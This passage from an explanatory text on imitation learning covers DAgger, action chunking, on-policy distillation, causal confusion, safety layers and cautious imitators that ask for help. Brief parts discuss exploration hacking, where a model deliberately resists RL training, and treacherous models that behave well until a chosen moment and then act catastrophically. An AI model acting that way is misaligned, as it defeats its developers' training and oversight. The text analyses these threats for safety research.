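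Failures of the theorem's assumptions probably explain more of DAgger's practical success. Foster and colleagues cite nine papers from 2013 to 2024 in which interactive imitation worked well. Their theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the demonstrator, and they note that it may not account for practical problems such as failures of this assumption. The guarantee for plain cloning also relies on exact copying, which is practically impossible when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues proved their exponential lower bounds only for learners limited to recordings, so the bounds don't cover DAgger. Robots often have continuous actions and learn from human demonstrators that no network can represent exactly.

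### Human takeover, added noise and action chunking

DAgger is a lot of work for the demonstrator. A half-mile drive produces 2,250 images to label, and the person has to say how they would steer while the learner is steering. Human-gated DAgger reduces this burden. A person watches the learner and takes control only when they judge that it is starting to go wrong, and their actions while in control become labels in the training data.

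Noise injection produces data on how to recover from being pushed off course, without running the flawed learner. A computer adds small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions during the task, and the recording pairs each situation with the action the demonstrator intended. However, these disturbances may not resemble the learner's real errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that moderate noise in a minority of the demonstrations raised a simulated robot's success rate at some settings, while a poorly chosen amount lowered it.

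Action chunking changes the policy rather than the data. The policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before it processes another camera image. Executing ten actions per decision turns a 300-step task into 30 decisions, so an error has fewer chances to produce an unfamiliar view that leads to another error. In the system that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be hard, executing four or eight actions at a time reduced a diffusion policy's errors. The drawback is slower reactions. Some leading robot policies run for half a second to a second without new camera input, and a van at ALVINN's top speed covers about 4.5 meters in half a second.

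### Does chunking work by limiting compounding error?

Many robotics papers say that correcting the learner on its own mistakes helps. Zeng and colleagues compared this explanation with one based on the demonstrator's memory. A person fitting a leg to a table may pause for a second to check the alignment and then push the leg in. Most imitation policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, which don't show how long a pause has lasted. A policy that chooses a new action at every step may therefore keep pausing until time runs out, but one that commits to a long sequence of actions will get past the pause.

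To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues wrote a program that assembled the table in simulation using only information also available to the policy. Policies trained on the program's demonstrations did best when they executed one action at a time. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program, policies did best when they executed several actions at a time, as they had with human demonstrations.

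They then used human-gated DAgger to test whether chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If it does, correcting the learner's errors should make chunking less necessary. They started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they collected 50 failed runs, and a person marked when each failure began. The simulator returned to that moment, and the demonstrator program completed the task from there. Each round added 40 of these corrections to the training data. The researchers repeated this process for each of five chunk lengths with both versions of the program, so the person marked 1,500 failures in total.

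The corrections shifted the best chunk length slightly shorter for the program without hidden pauses, and didn't shift it noticeably for the other. They mostly fixed basic failures, such as missing the hole or failing to screw in the leg. But the robot still got stuck in repeated alignment movements, because the corrections contained the same hidden pauses as the original demonstrations. DAgger can add situations missing from the data, but it can't supply information that the demonstrator uses and the learner never sees.

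A longer memory worked better. Policies that saw the last 16 or 20 frames of human demonstrations did best when they executed only one or two actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues also tested a real robot that had to shake exactly one pill out of a bottle. With eight frames of memory and two actions per decision, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The best version with two frames executed eight actions per decision and succeeded in 15, a difference small enough to be chance.

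These results don't rule out compounding error. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the program without hidden pauses did best when it executed four actions at a time. The DAgger test also covered only one simulated task. On another task, T. T. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that long chunks helped even when the demonstrator had no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long chunks helped there because there was too little training data, or because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 percent of the time.

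### A teacher that grades the student's text

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S} \left[ \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \big) \right]$$

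Here x is the prompt, y is the student's answer, and π_S and π_T are the student and the teacher. The KL divergence is the average, over the tokens the student might write next, of the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. If the student writes a token with a probability of 50 percent and the teacher with a probability of 0.5 percent, the logarithm is log 100, or about 4.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero.

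The usual loss for behavior cloning penalizes the learner for giving low probability to things the demonstrator does. The loss used here instead penalizes the learner for doing things the demonstrator would rarely do, which is closer to the alignment standard of safety. But it may teach the learner only one of the demonstrator's several good approaches.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) cites DAgger as an inspiration. The lab's researchers first trained a base model with 8 billion parameters on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition to 60 percent. They extrapolated that reaching 70 percent with more of the same training would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation reached 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts and used 9 to 30 times less computation than the extrapolated run. The higher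 figure includes the computation needed to generate the teacher's example answers.

They also quote results from the developers of the Qwen3 models. From a starting score of 55 percent, RL reached 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent in 1,800. In RL, the student gets one grade for a whole answer, whereas in distillation the teacher grades every token. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the skill. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 have also adopted on-policy distillation.

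### Fine-tuning on another model's text

The alternative, SFT on text that the teacher wrote, can damage abilities unrelated to the training data. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* (2026), models trained on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and instruction following, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that require long reasoning. Weak teachers don't fully explain this, since Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger.

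The researchers tentatively suggest that the student picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it badly. A little further training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance, though those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests. In another experiment, half the training examples carried a label for mode A and half a label for mode B. The damage appeared only when the prompt selected mode B. The model therefore still had the ability, but the training had changed when the model used it.

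This matters for safety because developers might want to train a model they distrust on text from one they trust. The researchers mention exploration hacking, in which a model resists RL by deliberately avoiding the behavior its developers want to reinforce. SFT on another model's outputs could get around this, but would be less useful if it also made the model worse at reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much SFT damages a model's earlier abilities and whether training on the model's own text avoids the damage. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports little or no damage from training models on their own answers, but Thinking Machines Lab found that such training reduced a model's ability to follow instructions at every practical learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found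 that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage from specialized training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT when both reached similar performance on a new task. How much a model forgot depended on how far its behavior on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model loses in further training. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its score on following instructions fell from 85 to 79 percent. The lab then used the original model as the teacher, which raised the instruction score to 83 percent and the document score to 41 percent. A developer might be able to restore safety training in the same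 way, but the lab did not test that.

### The cost of visiting bad situations

A learner has to get into a bad situation before anyone can correct what it does there. This carries little risk in a simulator that can go back to the moment before a failure, and usually little when the output is text that nobody acts on. It is risky in a van with a person inside, or for an AI agent that can delete real files. Human-gated DAgger reduces the danger only if the person notices the problem in time. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the person marked failures after they had happened.

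The bound μεH is also weakest where safety matters most, because μ is large when a mistake is irreversible. A label for the situation after such a mistake comes too late. Labels for the moments just before it can still help, but the demonstrator can provide them only if the learner gets that close to making the mistake.

The labels may also be worse after the learner has made a mistake. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student solved as plain arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave large penalties to the words that began the mistaken line of reasoning. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because it rated that answer as highly likely given the reasoning before it.

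Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured how often teachers can correctly finish a student's partial answer. One teacher solved 61 percent of a set of competition problems on its own, but only 29 percent when it continued from the first half of a student's answer and 22 percent when it continued from the first 90 percent. A second teacher's score fell less, from 47 to 37 percent at the halfway point. The researchers did not test how well the teachers continued their own half-finished answers, so part of the drop may come from the length of the text rather than the student's mistakes.

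Other work suggests that the mistakes matter. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that teachers become markedly less accurate as they continue from longer pieces of incorrect answers. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses "prefix failure" to mean text that already contains errors and can't lead to the right answer unless the writer retracts part of it. It also describes a separate problem in which the student gets stuck repeating itself. The teacher then predicts more repetition, so its grades don't discourage it.

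One response is to trust the teacher only near the beginning of an answer. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the first 20 percent of each student answer worked better than training on all of it. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the whole answer when it is correct and only the beginning when it is wrong. Neither approach teaches the student to recover from mistakes late in a wrong answer, which was the original reason for training on its own text.

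Zhang and colleagues instead trained the teacher to recover by giving it unfinished student answers and using RL to reward correct results. The first teacher's success rate from the halfway point rose from 29 to 50 percent, but it became 6.6 percentage points worse at solving problems from the start. A student that learned from this teacher averaged 35.3 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 31.5 percent for one that learned from the original teacher.

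These measurements are of models, but people may have similar trouble. A good driver has rarely been half off the road at an angle, and may not know from a camera image alone which way to steer. DAgger assumes the labels are right, so if they are wrong in dangerous situations, the learner will learn the wrong way to recover.

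## What happens when the world differs from the demonstrations?

A learner's own errors can lead it into situations that the demonstrator never recorded. Other differences between training and use have causes outside the learner, and would create problems even if it copied the demonstrator perfectly.

| Source of the shift | Example with ALVINN |
|---|---|
| The learner's own errors | The van drifts toward the verge, where the driver never went |
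| New situations | Snow covers the edges of the road |
| Changed dynamics | A heavy load makes the van turn less for the same steering |
| Missing information | The driver pulled over for a siren, which a camera can't pick up |

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of situations changes but the right response to each one doesn't. If a self-driving car's demonstrations didn't include snow, for example, recordings of someone driving in snow would help. A heavy load changes how the car handles, so the old recordings give the wrong steering even for a familiar camera image. If the demonstrator reacted to a siren that the camera couldn't record, identical images come with different actions, and more images won't reveal the reason.

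These shifts can also happen together. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be wrong for this cup, or the movement may have come too late. An engineer can't tell from the failure alone which of these to fix.

### When more information makes the copy worse

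A learner can also fail because it receives too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn from the same recordings of a person driving. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered.

In the recordings, the brake light predicts braking very well, so the network that can see it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, this network doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The network that can't see the light has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians, and it drives well. In this failure, called causal confusion, the learner mistakes an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't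 reveal the mistake, because the light predicts braking there too.

De Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate a demonstrator on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave some networks the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. But the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the demonstrator's actions better but played worse.

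The researchers had planted the misleading input in these tests, so they also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A driving network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving data better than one that didn't. But when it drove in the game, it needed more interventions (2.9 on average, compared with 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5, compared with 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

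In the table-assembly experiments described in the previous section, giving the learner a longer memory helped because the human demonstrators' pauses depended on what had just happened. But a record of the past can contain both the reasons for a demonstrator's actions and a misleading shortcut, and a learner can't always tell from recordings which is which.

De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. They train one network with a random selection of its inputs blanked out each time, so that it can act on any subset of them. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so they run the network with only some of these, record the total reward of each run, and estimate how much each input helps. Alternatively, they ask the demonstrator about the situations where the network's actions vary most between subsets.

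On the two control tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of runs. In Pong and one other game, it did as well as a network that had never seen the misleading symbol. Asking the demonstrator did not work in the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from distractions, which raw camera pixels don't do, and de Haan and colleagues tested it only in simplified settings. The larger safety problem is that the method has to run wrong policies to find out that they are wrong, which in the driving example means letting the car ignore a pedestrian.

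Later methods avoid some of these experiments by making more assumptions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the previous action, and needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the state in which each demonstration starts. It proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never removes an input that the demonstrator used, and applies the method to two small simulated systems.

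The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix or laborious queries to the demonstrator, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

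*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite problem, in which the demonstrator knows something the learner doesn't. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The learner sees many recordings of which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but nothing that reveals the prize's location beforehand.

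Let θ be the box with the prize and A the box that someone opens. When the learner watches the demonstrator open box 1, it can correctly infer where the prize is:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(A=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \cdot \frac12}{1 \cdot \frac12 + 0 \cdot \frac12} = 1$$

Now the learner has to choose. It has seen the demonstrator open each box half the time, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize. But the learner's choice had nothing to do with where the prize was. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(A = 1), which leaves the probabilities for θ unchanged:

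$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(A=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty self-delusion. The learner has made no statistical error in copying, because the demonstrator does open each box half the time, given what the learner can see. But the learner still gets the frog half the time. The guarantees in the earlier sections don't cover this case, because they assume that the demonstrator's choice depends only on things the learner also sees.

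In a longer task, the delusion also affects later choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a deluded learner plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of their previous value. But the learner also counts its own choice as a demonstrator's choice, which multiplies those odds by six, so they double overall despite the loss.

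The deluded learner settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one run, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. A learner that treated its own choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

The same thing can happen in text. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu. A language model may write this as a guess, then continue as if the statement came from someone who had seen the menu. If developers add the model's text to a later training set, the next model will learn the guess as a fact. The effect is small when the conversation contains enough evidence to show whether the statement is true, and it disappears when the demonstrator had no information hidden from the model.

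More recordings don't solve the problem, because the demonstrator's choices in them still reflect the hidden fact. Letting the learner act and having a demonstrator who knows the fact say what they would have done next does solve it. This is close to DAgger, but the reason for doing it is different. A self-deluding learner needs DAgger's corrections however well it predicts the demonstrator, even though perfect prediction would otherwise leave little to gain from them. RL should also help, because it trains a model on the consequences of its own guesses.

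### Canceling disturbances with adaptive control

For changed dynamics, engineers can combine a learned policy with a controller that corrects for unexpected forces. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, start from the distance between where the demonstrator would have taken the system and where the learner actually takes it. This distance is at most the sum of two others:

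$$\text{total gap} \;\le\; \text{gap from imperfect copying} \;+\; \text{gap from disturbances and model errors}$$

To reduce the copying gap, the learner matches both the demonstrator's action and how that action would change in slightly different states. For ALVINN, this would mean learning how much harder the driver would steer if the van were ten centimeters further left. To reduce the other gap, the controller predicts where the system should be, compares the prediction with where the system is, and attributes the difference to an unknown force. It then adjusts the policy's command to cancel that force.

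Engineers can then calculate in advance an upper limit on the average total gap. More demonstrations shrink the part of this limit due to copying errors, but not the part due to disturbances. The proof requires a model of the system that is accurate on the demonstrations and known limits on how strong the disturbances can be. Under the demonstrator's control, the system must also return to its path after a disturbance at a known minimum rate. Gahlawat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system described by four numbers, using 20 demonstrations. Under disturbances, the learned policy became unstable on its own but stayed close to the demonstrator's path when the controller was added.

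An imitator that stays close to the demonstrator can still be unsafe if the demonstrator's path runs along the edge of a dangerous area. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) simulated a drone that had learned from ten demonstrations to fly in a circle touching two forbidden areas. The drone entered these areas even without disturbances. When there were disturbances, the controller kept the drone nearer the circle, but it still entered the forbidden areas.

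The researchers then trained the policy against the worst case within a chosen distance of the demonstrated states, and added a penalty for coming too close to a forbidden area. In simulation, the new policy left the circle near those areas and stayed out of them. This doesn't guarantee safety, because the researchers chose the distance by trial and the training only penalizes violations. The method also assumes that the drone's motors can counter any unmodeled force. It requires information about how the demonstrator's action would change in nearby states, which a planning program can supply but a human pilot usually can't.

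This approach requires a very large safety margin when the accepted risk of an accident is very small. In Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's formula, the margin is proportional to the chosen distance divided by the square root of the accepted risk. With two boundaries and a distance of one centimeter, a 5 percent risk requires a margin of about 6 centimeters, while a one-in-a-million risk requires 14 meters.

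### Adapting after deployment

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, deal only with covariate shift, where the same robot encounters states that the expert demonstrations did not cover. Their method adds easily collected recordings of unknown quality, including random behavior, and trains a second network to estimate how expert-like each recorded action is. The policy then gives more weight to the more expert-like actions.

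They tested the policy on four simulated robots, with random noise added to the states. The table gives its scores before any adaptation, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Robot and noise | Plain behavior cloning | Yoon and Seo's method |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no noise | 95 | 94 |
| Hopper, strongest noise | 10 | 62 |
| Ant, no noise | 93 | 93 |
| Ant, strongest noise | 6 | 39 |

During use, the method estimates how likely each state would be in the training data. If the states stay unfamiliar for more than 20 steps, the policy trains on its recent behavior, weighted by the second network's estimate of how expert-like that behavior was. This raised scores further and worked better than updating all the time.

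Yoon and Seo don't prove a limit on harm. A robot can crash well within 20 steps, and no demonstrator checks the new training data. The network that evaluates this data was trained on the original recordings, so its evaluations are probably least reliable in the unfamiliar states where the robot now depends on them.

### Allowing only verified actions

A safety layer doesn't need the policy to be right. It checks each action the policy proposes, and replaces any that it can't verify as safe. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built one for highway driving. They score an action a in situation s by

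$$w(s,a) = \min_{\text{own later actions}} \;\; \max_{\text{others' actions}} \;\; \max_{\text{later times}} \; d$$

where d is zero or less as long as the car has not hit anything. An action is safe if w is at most zero, meaning that the car could still avoid a collision whatever the other drivers did within their assumed limits of speed and acceleration. In practice, the program checks whether emergency braking or a simple evasive maneuver would work.

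The program can't check every possible acceleration, so it uses a limit on how much the worst-case clearance can change as the acceleration changes. Suppose that accelerating at 1 meter per second squared leaves at least 2 meters of clearance in the worst case, and that changing the acceleration by 1 meter per second squared can reduce this clearance by at most 4 meters. Every acceleration within half a meter per second squared is then safe too. The program divides the possible actions into boxes, uses this limit to verify whole boxes, and moves any unverified action into the nearest safe box. It also stores the last verified escape maneuver and carries it out if it finds no safe box at the next step. If the car starts with a safe action available, it therefore stays safe for the whole run.

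Geiger and Straehle tested the layer on recordings of about 1,500 cars on a straight stretch of highway. The table gives results for one of the two types of policy they tried.

| Method | Average distance from the human driver's path | Runs with a crash or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer in training and use | 0.59–0.60 | 0% |
| Safety layer in use only | 0.60 | 0% |
| No safety layer | 0.47 | 13% |
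| Penalty for collisions in training | 0.48 | 22% |

The layer eliminated crashes but made the imitation somewhat less accurate. In theory, if the policy trains without the layer, the layer may push the car into places where the policy never learned to drive, and the imitation error can grow with the square of the horizon instead of linearly. In this test, training with the layer made very little difference.

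The result of zero depends on the traffic model, in which the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react to the learner. The researchers also left out cars behind the learner and runs that started in an unsafe position. Checking boxes also becomes impractical with more controls. Ten divisions each for steering and braking make 100 boxes, but ten for each joint of a seven-jointed robot arm make 10 million.

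### Why these guarantees don't cover language-model agents

An agent that sends emails, edits files and runs programs needs to predict how people and software will respond, unlike a language model that only writes text. For the simulated drone, a known equation predicts how the twelve numbers describing its state will change, but nobody has such an equation for a company's computer network or for the people who read the agent's emails.

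The proofs also assume that small changes have small effects. This is reasonable for acceleration, but one extra space in a command can change which files it deletes. We therefore learn little about similar commands by verifying one. The disturbances also have no known limit, since a web page can contain any text, including instructions written to mislead the agent.

Even with a perfect model of the world, engineers would still have to define which outcomes are unsafe. Two straight lines were enough for the drone, but misleading a customer or leaking a secret is much harder to define with a formula. A car can usually brake if nothing else is safe, while an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

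Safety layers can still work when designers control what an agent's actions can do. For example, a program can block every command that would write outside one folder. If the program is correct, it protects the files outside that folder however unfamiliar the situation is, but it doesn't prevent other harms, such as the agent giving someone dangerous advice.

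## Can an imitator know when to stop or ask for help?

Plain behavior cloning produces an action in every situation, even one that its demonstrations don't cover. An imitator could instead stop or ask the demonstrator what to do. It would have to ask before it made a serious mistake, but an imitator that always asked wouldn't save the demonstrator any work.

### Answering only when all hypotheses agree

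*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turns this trade-off into a precise learning problem called KWIK learning. An adversary chooses each input, and the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know" and then observes it. If any prediction is more than a set distance from the truth, the whole run counts as a failure. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen δ and the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit.

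Their example is a bar with regular customers. One of them starts a fight every time he comes, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two are, and wants to use the list of customers present to predict whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit every evening so far, and predicts only when all of them lead to the same prediction. Otherwise it answers "I don't know", and the evening's outcome then rules out at least one pair, so it can give this answer at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for every possible group of customers might need 1,024 evenings.

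Taylor and colleagues saw KWIK learning as a possible tool for alignment. They retell a parable about a network that seemed to have learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to measure brightness instead. A KWIK learner that considered both tank type and brightness as hypotheses would ask for help when it saw an American tank in sunshine.

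A learner that must never make a mistake may need to ask a great many questions. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when some unknown subset of n conditions all hold. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most n + 1 times. A KWIK learner, which must ask instead of guessing, may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million for 40 conditions. Noise increases the number further. The method in *Knows What It Knows* needs 738 questions to estimate, with 95 percent confidence and to within 5 percentage points, how often a driver turns left at a junction. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out that the list of hypotheses not yet ruled out can also take up an exponential amount of memory.

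The guarantee also needs realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is correct. Li and colleagues left the case where none is correct as an open problem. According to Taylor and colleagues, a later version of KWIK handles some such cases, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even when all the hypotheses are linear.

### An imitator that underestimates every action

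People often act differently in the same situation, so one answer from a demonstrator rarely proves a hypothesis wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can handle this. It starts with a collection of demonstrator models, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation, and a prior weight for each model. At every step, it does the following:

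1. Rank the models by their current weights. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.
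4. If the demonstrator chose, update the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to that choice.

Written as a formula, the probability of asking is

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \; \min_{\pi \text{ kept}} \pi(a \mid \text{history})$$

Suppose three models, A, B and C, predict whether a driver will turn left or right.

| | Left | Right | Probability of asking |
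|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Lowest of A, B and C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lowest of A and B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

While the imitator keeps all three models, it asks 80 percent of the time. If the models start with equal weights and α is 0.001, the imitator drops C after the driver answers "left" three times in a row, because C then has less than a thousandth of the total weight. The imitator then turns left by itself 80 percent of the time, turns right by itself 10 percent and asks the remaining 10 percent. C can return if later answers favor it.

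To see why this is cautious, suppose that A describes the driver correctly and that turning right is dangerous. The driver turns right 10 percent of the time. While the imitator is still considering C, it turns right by itself with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.8, in which case the driver turns right 10 percent of the time. The total probability of a right turn is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Once the imitator stops considering C, the total falls to 0.11. In general, as long as the imitator keeps the correct model, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, so the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

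Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a made-up travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves for good once the recommendations clearly don't match the mix they want. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run and never lost a client. Most steps involved no client, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of the requests.

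### How strong is the guarantee?

Most theory of imitation learning assumes that the task restarts, so mistakes in one attempt don't carry over to the next. Cohen and colleagues assume no restarts. They give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients and can't start over with a client after a mistake.

Their results depend on w, the prior weight of the correct model. The imitator keeps the correct model at every step, forever, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. In the example with the driver, this is 99.7 percent. The theorem about questions limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time:

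$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Here |A| is the number of actions. The imitator may never stop asking questions completely, but its questions must become rare, because the sum would be infinite if the probability of asking stayed above any fixed positive level.

The main theorem is about events that the demonstrator would rarely cause. Let p be the probability of some bad event in the first t steps if the demonstrator takes every action. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the imitator still keeps the correct model. The proof shows that

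$$q \, \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t^2 s}{q}\right)^{1/3}\right) \le p$$

and Cohen and colleagues solve this for an upper limit on q. As p goes to zero, so does the limit on q. Nobody has to tell the imitator which events are bad, and the theorem doesn't assume that there is a worst possible outcome.

However, the limit on q shrinks extremely slowly. In the example with three models, s is 168 billion. To guarantee that q is at most 1 percent over 1,000 steps, p would have to be smaller than one divided by a number with about 1.1 million digits. The limit on the number of questions is also very loose. For the travel agent, it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weights, whereas the imitator asked 487 questions.

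The factor of 1 + θ gives a better idea of typical behavior. If the imitator asks for help with probability 0.8 on each of three steps and 0.1 on each of the next ten, any particular sequence of events is at most 1.8³ × 1.1¹⁰, or about 15, times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. The theorem's bound is much weaker because a bad event might happen mainly in runs where the imitator stays uncertain for unusually long. Cohen and colleagues think tighter bounds may be possible.

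The theorem also requires that nobody treats the imitator differently from the demonstrator. A client who takes offense at learning that a machine wrote the email would break this condition, even if the demonstrator would have written the same words.

### What the guarantee costs

Cohen and colleagues name realizability as a main weakness, and concede that any computer model of a demonstrator will differ from the real demonstrator. They think it plausible that if the closest available model rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they haven't proved it. Asking more questions may not make up for a missing model. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the demonstrator's policy lies outside the learner's class, the learner can't get better statistical guarantees by querying an expert, even one who reports how much reward to expect after each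 action.

The imitator must also choose α without knowing w. A smaller α makes it less likely to drop the correct model, but makes it ask more questions. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit on the number of questions grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w.

Cohen's AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented the algorithm as a way to limit the harm from models that predict well until a chosen moment and then propose something catastrophic. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case with 1,000 decisions and 1,000 models of a perfectly predictable person, only one of which is correct. On one decision, all 999 wrong models agree on the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model warns against the right action. Every decision looks the same, with one model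 against 999, but the lone model is correct only once, so the imitator has to ask for help all 1,000 times. Methods that tolerate some mistakes usually need a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of models, which is about ten here.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a less demanding rule. When models disagree, the imitator follows the side with more weight, as long as the malicious models together don't have enough weight to have changed which side that is. The number of questions it asks then depends mostly on how much prior weight the malicious models have relative to the correct one. Christiano agreed that this solves the problem for predictable people, but thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected it to be small, because a treacherous model has to compute both the right answer and when to deviate from it, which should make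 it more complicated than an honest one. Neither had a way to measure the ratio.

Running the models is a separate problem. In theory, the collection could contain every program that runs in a limited time, with more weight on shorter programs, but no computer could run them all. Christiano pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that efficient learning methods tend to find one good hypothesis and run only that one. Comparing many hypotheses at each step multiplies the computation needed for every decision.

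Finally, the demonstrator has to be available to answer questions for as long as the imitator runs, and the imitator has to be able to wait safely for the answers. An automated travel agent can wait an hour, but a self-driving car on a highway can't. Christiano also raised the possibility that many systems might stop and ask at the same moment, which could be a disaster if people had come to depend on them.

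### Using similar situations instead of Bayesian models

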